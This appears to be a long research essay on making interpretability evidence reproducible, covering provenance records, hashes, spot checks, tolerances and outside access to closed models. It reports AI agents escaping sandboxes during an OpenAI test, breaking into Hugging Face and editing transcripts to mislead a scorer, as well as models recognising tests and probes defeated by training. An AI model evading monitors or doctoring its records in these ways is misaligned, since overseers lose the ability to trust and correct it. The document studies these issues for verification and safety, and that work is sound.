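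Genomics also has better reference answers. The DNA that Kanwal and colleagues used comes with an agreed list of true variants, so a researcher who gets two different lists can check which is more accurate. Circuit researchers have reference answers only for models built or trained to follow known rules. For GPT-2 small, they compare new circuits with the one that Wang and colleagues found by hand, which is itself a research result. Neuroimaging is closer to interpretability in this respect. Gronenschild and colleagues showed that FreeSurfer's versions disagreed and called for a formal test of which was accurate.

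The size of these effects doesn't carry over directly to interpretability. The outlines of deep brain structures changed so much because the program made a series of decisions, each affecting the next. Applying a probe to a fixed prompt involves no such series in most models, and in Khatri's experiments rounding changed fewer than one in a thousand of the probe verdicts. The brain imaging results are a better warning for methods that do build on their own decisions, such as ACDC's step-by-step search, the training of sparse autoencoders, and any analysis of text that the model writes itself.

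## What a saved intermediate needs on record to count as evidence

Before relying on a saved file, a checker first needs to know that it came from the stated model, inputs and code. They can't tell this from the numbers alone, because activations from GPT-2 small look much like those from a fine-tuned copy. They depend on what the researcher recorded when making the file.

### Provenance as a graph

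The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for such records. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities behind a piece of data. It uses three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a set of model weights.
- An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. Running a model on prompts is an activity.
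- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity. Both a researcher and the software they run can be agents.

Links between these make a graph. For the invented probe study, in which a researcher trains one probe per layer of GPT-2 small on 5,000 prompts, the main links are:

| Activity | Entities it uses | Entities it generates |
|---|---|---|
| Convert text to tokens | Prompts, vocabulary | Token numbers |
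| Run the model | Token numbers, weights, code | Activations |
| Train the probes | Activations, labels | 12 probes |
| Test the probes | Probes, test activations, labels | Table of right and wrong answers |
| Plot | Table | Figure |

A checker starts at the figure and follows the links back to the prompts and weights. Editing the prompts creates a new entity, so the checker can also use the graph to spot the leftover activations described earlier, because the labels would link back to the new prompts while the activations would still link to the old ones.

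The recorded links have to describe what influenced the output. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, if a script loads new prompts but saves old activations from a cache, the saved activations don't derive from the new prompts.

### What a content hash shows

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 64-character hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and no published method can construct another file with the same hash. If a downloaded file's hash matches the one in a paper, the file is the one the researcher hashed.

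A matching hash doesn't show which model produced the file. A researcher who loads the wrong model and hashes the result gets a valid hash of the wrong activations. The dataset mentioned earlier, with the same placeholder sentence in all 150,000 records, would also have passed a hash check. A hash gives even less protection if it is stored next to the file in a folder where someone could replace both. Publishing the hash in the paper or in a public archive with a fixed date avoids this.

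Hashes can connect the files in a provenance graph. If the record for the activations includes the hash of the token file, a reader can detect a later change to the tokens. But whoever wrote the record is still only asserting that a particular model turned those tokens into those activations, and testing that claim requires running the model.

A hash also doesn't specify how to read the bytes. Both bf16 and fp16 use two bytes per number, and the two bytes that represent 1 in bf16 represent 1.875 in fp16. A program that assumes the wrong format therefore reads the wrong numbers, even when the file's hash is correct.

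### A minimal record for one activation file

Suppose the researcher saves the residual stream after block 5, at the last token of each prompt. The file holds 5,000 × 768 numbers, about 15 megabytes in fp32. The following record would let someone else regenerate it:

| Field | Example | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small, exact revision, hash of the weights | Loading a fine-tuned or updated copy under the same name |
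| Tokens | Tokenizer revision and all 5,000 × 15 token numbers | Omitting the start marker, or a template inserting today's date |
| Location | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`, position 14, token "to" | Reading a neighbouring layer or token |
| Weight processing | Folding on, centring on | Combining centred activations with raw weights |
| Number format | fp32 throughout, TF32 off | Rounding more coarsely after a default changes, or misreading the bytes |
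| Batch shape | 64 × 15, and 8 × 15 for the last batch | Mistaking a different order of addition for a fault |
| GPU | One A100 | Expecting identical bits from different hardware |
| Library versions | TransformerLens, transformers, PyTorch and CUDA, plus the attention implementation | Missing a changed default or a bug fix |
| Code | Commit identifier, full command, no unsaved edits | Running a script that nobody kept |
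| Parent files | Hashes of the prompts, tokens and labels | Pairing old activations with new labels |
| Tolerance | Largest acceptable difference and the measurements behind it | Choosing a limit after seeing the difference |

Some fields look redundant but help readers catch different errors. The hash of the weights file identifies what the program loaded, and the processing flags record what it then did to the weights in memory. The token numbers record the model's input, and the tokenizer revision identifies what produced them. Including the token at position 14 as text lets a reader notice an off-by-one error without running anything, because the record would show "drink" instead of "to".

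Most of these fields need only one entry per run. Cankaya notes that the hardware, software versions, weights and division of work between GPUs usually stay fixed while a model is in use, but the batch size can vary. The record therefore needs the batch shape for each prompt, or a list of which prompts shared a batch.

### Capturing the record automatically

A script is an incomplete record because it describes only what was planned. *Facilitating bioinformatics reproducibility with QIIME 2 Provenance Replay* (Keefe, Dillon et al., 2023) calls this kind of record prospective provenance. Retrospective provenance describes what actually ran, on which data and in which environment. The two can differ if someone runs notebook cells out of order, for example by calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after saving half of the activations.

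Keefe and colleagues consider recording all this by hand tedious and error-prone, and think software should do it. Their example is QIIME 2, a platform for analysing biological data. Each time a user runs a step, QIIME 2 stores the history of all the preceding steps inside the result file and gives the result a unique identifier. Someone who receives only a final plot can therefore look up how the user made it.

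Provenance Replay reads these histories, joins them into a graph and writes a script that repeats the analysis. On a small laptop, it took a few seconds for one result and 8 to 10 minutes for an analysis with 450 results. It also warns users if a result has changed since QIIME 2 generated it. This check uses MD5, an older hash function. People can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so the check is better at catching accidental changes than deliberate ones. The history begins when the user imports data into QIIME 2, and the user still has to share that data.

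Westbrook, Varki and Thomas (2020), in *RepeatFS*, wanted to record any program without modifying it. RepeatFS is a file system that logs every time a program reads or writes a file, along with the program's command and a checksum of the program itself. To reconstruct the history of a file, it works backwards:

1. It finds every program that wrote to the file.
2. For each program, it finds all the files that the program had read before writing.
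3. It repeats both steps for those files until it reaches data from outside the file system.

The researchers tested RepeatFS on two pipelines in which nine programs performed about 1.5 million file operations. RepeatFS rebuilt the pipelines' scripts from the log alone and ran them on other servers. With the same software versions, the results were identical. On a second server, the researchers had upgraded one program and recompiled another with different defaults. Both results changed, and RepeatFS identified those two programs as the mismatches.

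RepeatFS treats a program's output as dependent on everything the program read earlier, so in W3C's example it would count the unused paint as a dependency. This could matter in interpretability, where a single notebook session may load several models. The log would show that the session had read two sets of weights and written an activation file, but not which weights produced the activations. It also wouldn't show the batch size, or whether the researcher had turned on centring, if those choices existed only in memory. The function that saves the activation file is better suited to recording these details.

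QIIME 2 and RepeatFS each keep histories in their own form. Leo, Crusoe and colleagues (2024), in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*, present a shared format, Workflow Run RO-Crate, which six workflow systems can write. An RO-Crate is a folder with a metadata file that lists the inputs, outputs and code and describes how they are connected. Large or private files can stay elsewhere, with only a link in the metadata. The format has three levels of detail:

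- *Process Run Crate* describes programs that someone ran one at a time, which suits many interpretability studies.
- *Workflow Run Crate* describes a run of a predefined workflow as a whole.
- *Provenance Run Crate* adds every step and intermediate file.

Leo and colleagues ran the same cancer-image workflow on two systems. The two records were nearly identical, and a separate tool could rerun the workflow from either. The reruns worked only because the records included the original file names, which the tool restored. Both systems had renamed the files to their hashes, but the image format requires a file and its companion folder to have matching names.

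The format is weakest on the computing environment. Leo and colleagues checked records from their conversion tool for 20 kinds of information and found 13, four of them only in part. The records lacked descriptions of the software environment and the hardware, so a researcher saving activations would have to add the library versions and the GPU. The format allows additions like these. Suetake and colleagues use it to store the biological features that Tonkaz compares, and an interpretability record could store expected head scores in the same way.

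### What 2026 interpretability papers record

Several interpretability papers from 2026 have parts of this record, usually produced by the researchers' own scripts. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes measurement errors found while studying how models decide to refuse requests. A manifest lists every number in the paper with a content hash, its provenance and the figure or table it supports. A script checks that the copies used for plotting match the main ones. The underlying arrays are in a public archive with their own hashes.

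Each figure also has what the paper calls a regeneration script. The script redraws the figure from a saved table without running the model, so it performs a cached reproduction. To regenerate the activations, someone has to start from the model names, layers, settings and seeds that the project records in a separate file.

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether similarity to known safe responses can identify unsafe ones. The analysis scripts stop with an error if a main score differs from its stored value. This catches an accidental change after an edit or a library update, but not a mistake already present when Kadadekar stored the value. The paper provides hashes of the rows in order rather than redistributing the prompts and responses, some of which are harmful. Readers who download the public datasets can use the hashes to confirm that they have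 the same examples.

Some settings are easy to overlook because they never appear in the code. Python's `hash()` normally gives the same text a different number each time the program starts. If a script uses those numbers to assign examples to cross-validation groups, the groups can change between runs even with a fixed seed. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, avoid this by sorting the group names and numbering them in order. They used cross-validation to choose the layer for each probe, so different groups could have led them to a different layer. They also give each random step its own seed, which keeps the data splits the same if someone runs the notebook cells in another order.

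Bajwa and Poesio's notebooks start from the model, so rerunning them regenerates the activations. Bajwa and Poesio also list what may change in a rerun: the scores from a commercial model that judges the answers, the last digits of results on a different GPU, and the wording of generated text.

A record is more useful if it also identifies what is missing. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and measured which neurons mattered for 14 tasks at every training step. Their ledger contains a SHA-256 hash for each file behind a claim. They report that the full tables for 40 steps of one training run are still on the training server and have no hash in the ledger, and that audit files cited in their reports are missing from the project folder.

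More seriously, they disclose that they trained the model once in bf16 and once in fp32 but can't confirm whether the two runs also differed in seed, learning-rate schedule or batch. They therefore can't attribute the differences in their results to the number format. Hashes of the output files don't resolve this, because they don't contain the training settings.

Even a complete record can't show that a calculation is correct. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how much each component of the model OLMo-3 contributed to a direction associated with refusal. The contributions should have added up to the total that the model wrote in that direction, but their sum was 3.05 times as large. An automatic check accepted this because it only required a ratio of at least 0.90. The code had left out a step: OLMo-3 normalises each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream. Including that step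 gave a ratio of 0.9999, and the check now also rejects ratios above 1.10. Hashes and version numbers would not have revealed the error, because the code had run exactly as recorded.

### Checking a random sample

A checker doesn't have to regenerate a whole file to test its origin. In a spot check of the probe study, the researcher and the checker would do the following:

1. The researcher computes a hash for each prompt's activations and publishes all 5,000 hashes along with the record.
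2. Someone else chooses prompts at random.
3. The researcher supplies the saved activations for those prompts, and the checker confirms that they match the published hashes.
4. The checker regenerates the activations and compares them with the saved ones, using the tolerance in the record.

The researcher needs to publish the hashes before the checker chooses prompts. Otherwise, a researcher who knew which prompts the checker had chosen could correct the saved intermediates for those prompts and leave the rest.

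If a fraction p of the activations is wrong, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − p. The probability that m checks all miss it is about

(1 − p)^m

If 5% of the file is wrong (p = 0.05), the chance that 59 checks (m = 59) find no wrong item is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, so they find at least one about 95% of the time. For the same chance of detection, a 10% fault rate takes 29 checks and a 1% rate takes about 300.

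Finding no faults in 59 checks is good evidence that the fault rate is below 5%, or 250 of the 5,000 prompts, but doesn't show it is zero. If one prompt were wrong, the spot check would find it 1.2% of the time. The method is therefore best suited to findings that depend on many prompts. Someone making a claim about a particular transcript should regenerate that transcript's activations.

The number of checks needed also depends on the type of fault. Loading the wrong model usually affects every activation, so a single check may be enough. Leftover activations affect only the prompts that the researcher edited. If those prompts all come from one template, checking some prompts from every template makes the fault easier to find.

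For GPT-2 small, the 59 prompts and any five others make one batch of 64, the original size, so a checker with the same type of GPU and the same software can usually expect an exact match. Any chosen prompts that were in the original last batch, which held only 8, need to be run separately in a batch of 8.

No published interpretability study appears to have used this procedure. The closest method comes from research on whether companies that host models run the ones they advertise. In *DiFR* (2025), the company sends a short fingerprint of its activations, and a verifier runs the advertised model and compares fingerprints. Each fingerprint is a random projection, which compresses a vector of 4,096 or more numbers into far fewer while roughly preserving distances. Two activations that differ only by rounding therefore have similar fingerprints, even though their content hashes would be completely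 different.

A company that substituted a cheaper, compressed model would still have to run the correct model to produce valid fingerprints, so cheating would save nothing. For saved activations, a fingerprint can usefully supplement a hash but can't replace it, because many different vectors project to the same fingerprint.

### How a loose tolerance can hide a changed file

If the checker has a different type of GPU, rounding alone usually changes the hash, so they have to compare the numbers directly and allow for small differences. Cankaya warns that this tolerance can give someone plausible deniability, and cites work showing how a model's outputs could hide messages within it.

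A change small enough to pass a tolerance check can still greatly affect a probe's score if it points along the probe's direction. Suppose each activation vector has a length of 100 and the tolerance is 2%, so a regenerated vector may differ from the saved one by up to 2. A probe's score is the vector's position along one direction, and the two classes have average scores of 1 and −1. A rounding error of length 2 spread evenly over 768 dimensions typically moves the score by 2/√768, or about 0.07. Someone who shifts each vector by 1.5 along the probe's direction stays within the tolerance but changes the score by the full 1.5. They could make a weak probe look accurate by moving the two classes apart in this way.

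A checker can detect a deliberate shift in the saved vectors by averaging the differences between the saved and regenerated vectors separately for each class. Rounding errors should mostly cancel out, but the shift remains. The checker can also run the published probe on both versions and compare the scores.

A single limit on the difference across the whole vector is especially weak if a few dimensions are much larger than the rest, because a difference that is small relative to the whole vector can be large relative to the smaller dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson found that one dimension accounted for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B's. Separate limits for each dimension avoid this problem. They should be set at the token position where the finding was measured, because Llama's large dimension did not dominate at the token where Reblitz-Richardson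 measured refusal.

Loose tolerances also make spot checks less effective. If 5% of items are wrong and the tolerance is so wide that the checker recognises only half of them, 59 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one, instead of 95%. Reaching 95% takes 119 checks.

Confidence intervals are usually too wide to use as tolerances for reproduced results. Bajwa and Poesio expect their results on other hardware to stay within their bootstrap confidence intervals. For one deception probe, the AUC-ROC was 0.657 with an interval of 0.62 to 0.69. This interval describes how much the score might vary with new test examples. On the same examples, rounding should change the score far less, so a drop to 0.63 would need an explanation even though it is inside the interval. Measured differences between correct runs, such as those TransformerLens publishes, are a better starting point for setting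 a tolerance.

### Storage and labour

The record takes almost no space. In the probe study, the token numbers take 150 kilobytes and the 5,000 hashes take another 160, compared with about 184 megabytes for the activations from all 12 layers. A researcher who can't store the activations could publish the record and the hashes alone. A checker with the same hardware and software could regenerate the activations and compare hashes, but a checker with a different GPU would need the original activations to test whether the new ones match within a tolerance.

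Keefe and colleagues consider hashing too slow for identifying very large files, so QIIME 2 uses random identifiers instead. At one gigabyte per second, a single processor would take about 260 days to hash the 20 pebibytes of activations behind Gemma Scope. Many machines can share the work, and each can hash its data while writing it, which avoids reading everything again. A random identifier is quick to create but doesn't change when the file does, so it can't replace a hash for detecting alterations.

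If people fill in the fields by hand, labour is the main burden. The program that saves the activations already has access to most of the information, including the library versions, the GPU, the batch shape and the processing flags. A laboratory could write one saving function that records these and use it in every project. The researcher would still have to choose the tolerance by running the model at least twice in different configurations to see how much correct results vary.

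Saving detailed results can also save computing time later. One of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on Llama gave erratic results. An afternoon's analysis of the saved arrays showed that the obvious next step, repeating the experiment with more examples, would not help at any feasible size, because the model already refused nearly all the prompts and the measurement had no room to change.

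## Who can check a safety claim that rests on model internals

A checker with a complete record knows what to run, but also needs access to the model. AI companies now cite evidence from inside their models when assessing their safety, and many of these models are private. What an outsider can verify depends on what the company gives them.

### What the checker holds

Suppose a company writes that "ablating this direction removes the deceptive behaviour". To find the direction, its researchers averaged the residual stream over deceptive answers, subtracted the average over honest ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1. They then removed the part of each activation that lies along this direction:

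x′ = x − (x · d) d

Let x be the activation and d the direction. If x is (5, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then x · d is 3.8 and the ablation leaves (2.72, −2.04), which has no component along d. In this invented case, the model lied in 60 of 200 test conversations normally and in 6 of 200 with d ablated.

An outsider could have one of five levels of access, each including the ones before it:

- *The paper only.* They can calculate that chance would almost never produce a drop from 60 to 6. They can also see whether the company tried ablating random directions for comparison.
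- *Saved results.* With the text of all 400 answers, they can grade the answers again. They might find that the ablated model stopped lying only because it stopped writing coherent sentences.
- *Saved activations.* They can recompute the direction and test how well it separates deceptive from honest answers. They can't redo the ablation, because that requires running the later layers.
- *Query access to internals.* They send prompts and interventions to a host, which runs the model and returns the results. They can repeat the ablation, try random directions and write new conversations.
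- *The weights.* They can do all of this on their own machines.

The table shows which of the five conditions for relying on saved files a checker can test at each level. The last two rows assume the checker also has the original prompts and code. Without those, the checker could run new tests but couldn't recreate the original test.

| Checker holds | Stated model, inputs and code | Regeneration gives nearly the same numbers | Finding survives small differences | Code reads the file correctly | Finding holds for other prompts and settings |
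|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | No | No | Roughly | No | No |
| Saved results | No | No | Partly | Partly | Only by resampling the saved answers |
| Saved activations | No | No | For the direction, not the ablation | Partly | Only by resampling |
| Query access | If they trust the host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Saved activations add little to what a checker can learn about this claim from saved results. They would add much more if the claim were about a probe, which a checker can retrain from activations alone. Even a checker who has the weights can't tell from them alone whether the company is serving the same model to its customers.

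### What outsiders receive about closed models

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's safety document for the model. The model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model away from directions they thought carried this suspicion. With some directions, the model took misaligned actions at rates of up to 8 or 9%, although the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had no such effect.

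Readers of the system card have only the published document. They can calculate that zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so some of the smaller increases could be chance. A rate of 8 or 9% is harder to explain by chance, but it is the highest of several results, and picking the highest exaggerates an effect. The random directions are a useful control, but nobody outside the company can repeat the steering or try other scenarios.

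Anthropic also used evidence from the model's internals in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The two models are trained together to make the reconstruction accurate. In the audit, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude treated a situation as a test without saying so, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods.

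They released the training code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also released code for their improved method of reading concepts from intermediate layers, with a demonstration on an open Qwen model. Outsiders can therefore test both methods thoroughly, but they can't use these releases to check what Anthropic found in Claude.

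This gap matters more as companies rely more on model internals. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from their text. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

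Sometimes even the company can't regenerate the evidence. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

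The agents had also looked for ways to edit their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. If a separate program had saved and hashed activations during the run, investigators could have compared them with the text. Henry considers it infeasible to save everything a model computes and suggests running probes for specific concepts instead.

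### How withheld material changed a reviewer's view

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with access to material left out of the public versions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues from the company's alignment assessment that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

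Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed one part of the report's internal version for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

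The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had described specific weaknesses only in the internal version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. That is a reasonable precaution, but it gave public readers too favourable a picture. Readers can't assume that withheld evidence is neutral, though one case doesn't establish that it is usually unfavourable.

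Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they didn't regenerate any results. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

An earlier review shows that a reviewer's confidence can depend on evidence from outside the report. In March, METR (2026) assessed an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It doubted that the alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because the model might recognise tests, and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

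METR had wider access for its November reviews. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers only part of the basis for its conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing, though they can't check it.

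Preparing files for an outside reviewer can also reveal mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained access to real systems during tests, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR, the company discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Recomputing the original count from the original files would not have revealed the fourth incident.

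### Repeating a closed model's result on an open one

When outsiders can't run a closed model, they can try the same experiment on an open one. In 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey reported that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could sometimes detect changes to their own activations. Lindsey injected a vector representing a concept into the model's residual stream and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed something, named the concept correctly, did so before its own text could have given the answer away, and stayed coherent. At the best layer and injection strength, about 20% of trials succeeded.

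An independent researcher repeated the test on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, an open model. They injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt, mostly at layer 84 of 126. Each combination had 20 trials, for a total of 400. No trial met all four criteria, and none of the 80 control trials without an injection produced a false alarm. The model wrote coherent text under weak injections but didn't name the concept, and under strong ones it repeated the concept in nonsensical text. Trying three other layers and a finer range of strengths didn't help.

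If Llama's true success rate at one of these combinations were 20%, it would fail 20 times in a row with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. The experiment is therefore good evidence against an effect of that size at the settings it covered, but weaker evidence about Llama in general, because Lindsey tried many more concepts.

Llama's failure counts against the idea that any sufficiently large chat model can do this, but it doesn't refute the finding about Opus. Llama and Opus differ in their training data, their later training and probably their size, and any of these could explain the different results. The researcher tentatively credits Anthropic's later training, but the experiment can't separate that from the other differences. A success on Llama wouldn't have confirmed the result for Opus either.

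Some differences came from the experiment itself. The researcher used other software to inject the vectors and rounded the model's weights to 8 bits so that they would fit on the eight rented GPUs. The GPUs had 640 gigabytes of memory, and the weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter but 405 at one. Rounding may have disturbed the activations, but the researcher could not afford to check. Lederman and Mahowald tested other large open models and found that the models could detect an anomaly without identifying the concept. This would fail Lindsey's criteria, but it suggests that open models may have part of the ability.

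### Remote access to internals

Researchers who can't afford the hardware for a large open model can use someone else's. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, hosts open models and lets users work with their activations remotely. They write their experiments with NNsight, a Python library. For the deception example, the process would be:

1. The checker writes code that names a layer and subtracts the component along the direction.
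2. NNsight sends these instructions to NDIF with the prompts.
3. NDIF's servers run the model and apply the change during the forward pass.
4. The checker receives only the values they asked to save, such as the logits.

A checker with query access to a hosted model can repeat an ablation instead of relying on saved results. But the host chooses the GPU, the number format and the library versions, and several users can share one loaded copy of the model. The checker should therefore save the host's settings with the results. If they doubt the host, they can run the same open weights elsewhere.

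A company could offer a similar service for a closed model, but none of the largest developers appears to do so publicly. Unrestricted access to activations would help people copy the weights. A linear layer computes y = Wx, where W is its table of weights. If x has 768 entries, someone who sees y for 768 linearly independent values of x can solve for all of W, apart from rounding error. A host can lower this risk by limiting the number of requests or returning only final answers and a few scores. Those restrictions would still allow a test of the deception claim.

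### Automated checkers

Access is of little use if nobody has time to check. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that evaluates interpretability studies by running their code. It checks whether the conclusions match the evidence, whether a separate run reproduces the results, and whether the findings extend to new data or models. Each check is a list of yes-or-no items. The system evaluates a study three times, and an item passes only if it passes every time.

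The system was tested on 30 studies: ten attempts by an AI agent to repeat known work, ten open-ended projects by an agent, and ten sets of human-written code. It agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the judgements. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, and 51 they missed. More than 90% of the studies had at least one reproducibility failure, often because packages were missing or arrays had the wrong shape.

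The researchers also tested two versions with less access. One could read only the final report, and the other had all the files but couldn't run the code. Their agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average, partly because they failed too many items. In this test, having the files without being able to run the code was a poor substitute for a full check.

In a study of a circuit for predicting acronyms, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's logits and the model's. MechEvalAgent reran the study and got 0.72, because the original had used only some of the examples. A script that recomputed 0.66 from the saved results would have confirmed the number without revealing the omission.

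In a small human comparison, experts rated the system's evaluations above 4.7 out of 5. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each study had only one judge, so the comparison doesn't measure how often two experts would agree.

A checker that knows the published answer can match it without discovering anything. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of circuits from six published analyses, including the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The agent had to work out what each component does. It could patch activations, inspect attention patterns and write its own prompts, and it made 6,382 tool calls. GPT-5 compared the agent's explanations with the published ones.

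The agent's explanations often matched the published findings, but Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised those findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single pass did about as well, so more freedom to experiment didn't consistently lead to better explanations.

The published explanations could also be wrong. Earlier researchers had called one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. In a test on 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Haklay and colleagues propose checking whether components said to share a function can replace each other in the model, a test that doesn't require a published explanation. Researchers could also test agents on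 small models trained to follow known but unpublished rules.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested how well agents reproduce machine learning research more generally. They selected 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference and fixed one result from each, a tolerance and a computing budget. Four agents attempted every paper once:

| What the original researchers released | What the agent has to do | Best agent's success rate |
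|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
| No weights | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

Only 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. Failed attempts used 29% of their computing budget on average, so lack of computing time was rarely the problem. The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

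An agent might also fail by measuring the wrong thing, such as a different model or a smaller dataset, and still report a number close to the published one. An automated auditor therefore traces each number back to the run that produced it. The score falls to zero if the agent copied the number from the paper, wrote it into the code, or presented a substitute measurement as the one requested. The auditor's verdicts on which attempts succeeded matched those of human graders with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

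Agents do much better with well-prepared files. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) had an agent repair each study's code, set up its software, write scripts to start the experiments and explain every decision in a guide. Agents based on four different models then attempted 1,029 measurements from 36 papers. Their average success rate rose from 76.4% with the original code to 92.6% with the prepared version. The starting rate is much higher than in RECLAIM partly because the test included only measurements that people had already reproduced. Saved score files never counted as new measurements.

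*ReproBridge* also sets its tolerance from five human runs of each experiment. With an average of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, a new result has to fall within

x̄ ± 2.776 × s × √(1 + 1/5)

or within 1% of the average if that is wider. The factor 2.776 gives a 95% prediction interval based on five runs. Suppose five runs of the invented ablation gave lying rates of 3.0%, 3.5%, 2.5%, 3.0% and 3.0%. The acceptable range would be about 1.9% to 4.1%, and a new result of 8% would need an explanation.

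### Objections to wider access

Security is the strongest reason not to publish everything. People could misuse the weights, and details of a monitoring method can help someone evade it. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training. A company that publishes its deception probe may therefore make the probe less useful.

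Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists computing and training details as examples of commercially sensitive information. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for withholding a table of results on test prompts, which may reveal little about how the company trained the model.

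Activations from real conversations raise privacy concerns even without the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated written descriptions from activations, and these revealed traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer them from the context. Removing names from a file of activations doesn't solve this problem. Companies can instead release activations from invented conversations, or let reviewers examine real ones in a controlled setting.

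Cost limits what outsiders can do even with open weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill 35 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Remote access and spot checks lower the cost, but someone still has to pay for the computing and the reviewers' time.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by bringing evaluators inside. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already objected that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but an evaluator without legal powers can still find a wrong number if it can run the model and publish its findings.

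A company can commit to its evidence without revealing it by publishing sealed hashes of the files when it makes the claim. A reviewer can later confirm that the files haven't changed. The company has to add a long random string to each file before hashing, or outsiders might guess the contents. In the invented example, there are about 82 billion ways to choose which 6 of the 200 conversations still contained lies, and a modern GPU could hash every possible list of verdicts within minutes. The random string makes guessing infeasible until the company reveals the string.

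A trusted third party could combine these approaches and regenerate the result:

1. The company publishes sealed hashes of the weights, the direction, the prompts and the answers.
2. The third party checks those files on secure machines, then repeats the ablation on conversations it selects at random.
3. It ablates random directions for comparison and tests new conversations that the company hasn't seen.
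4. It publishes the counts, the tolerance and a description of anything the company asked it to withhold.

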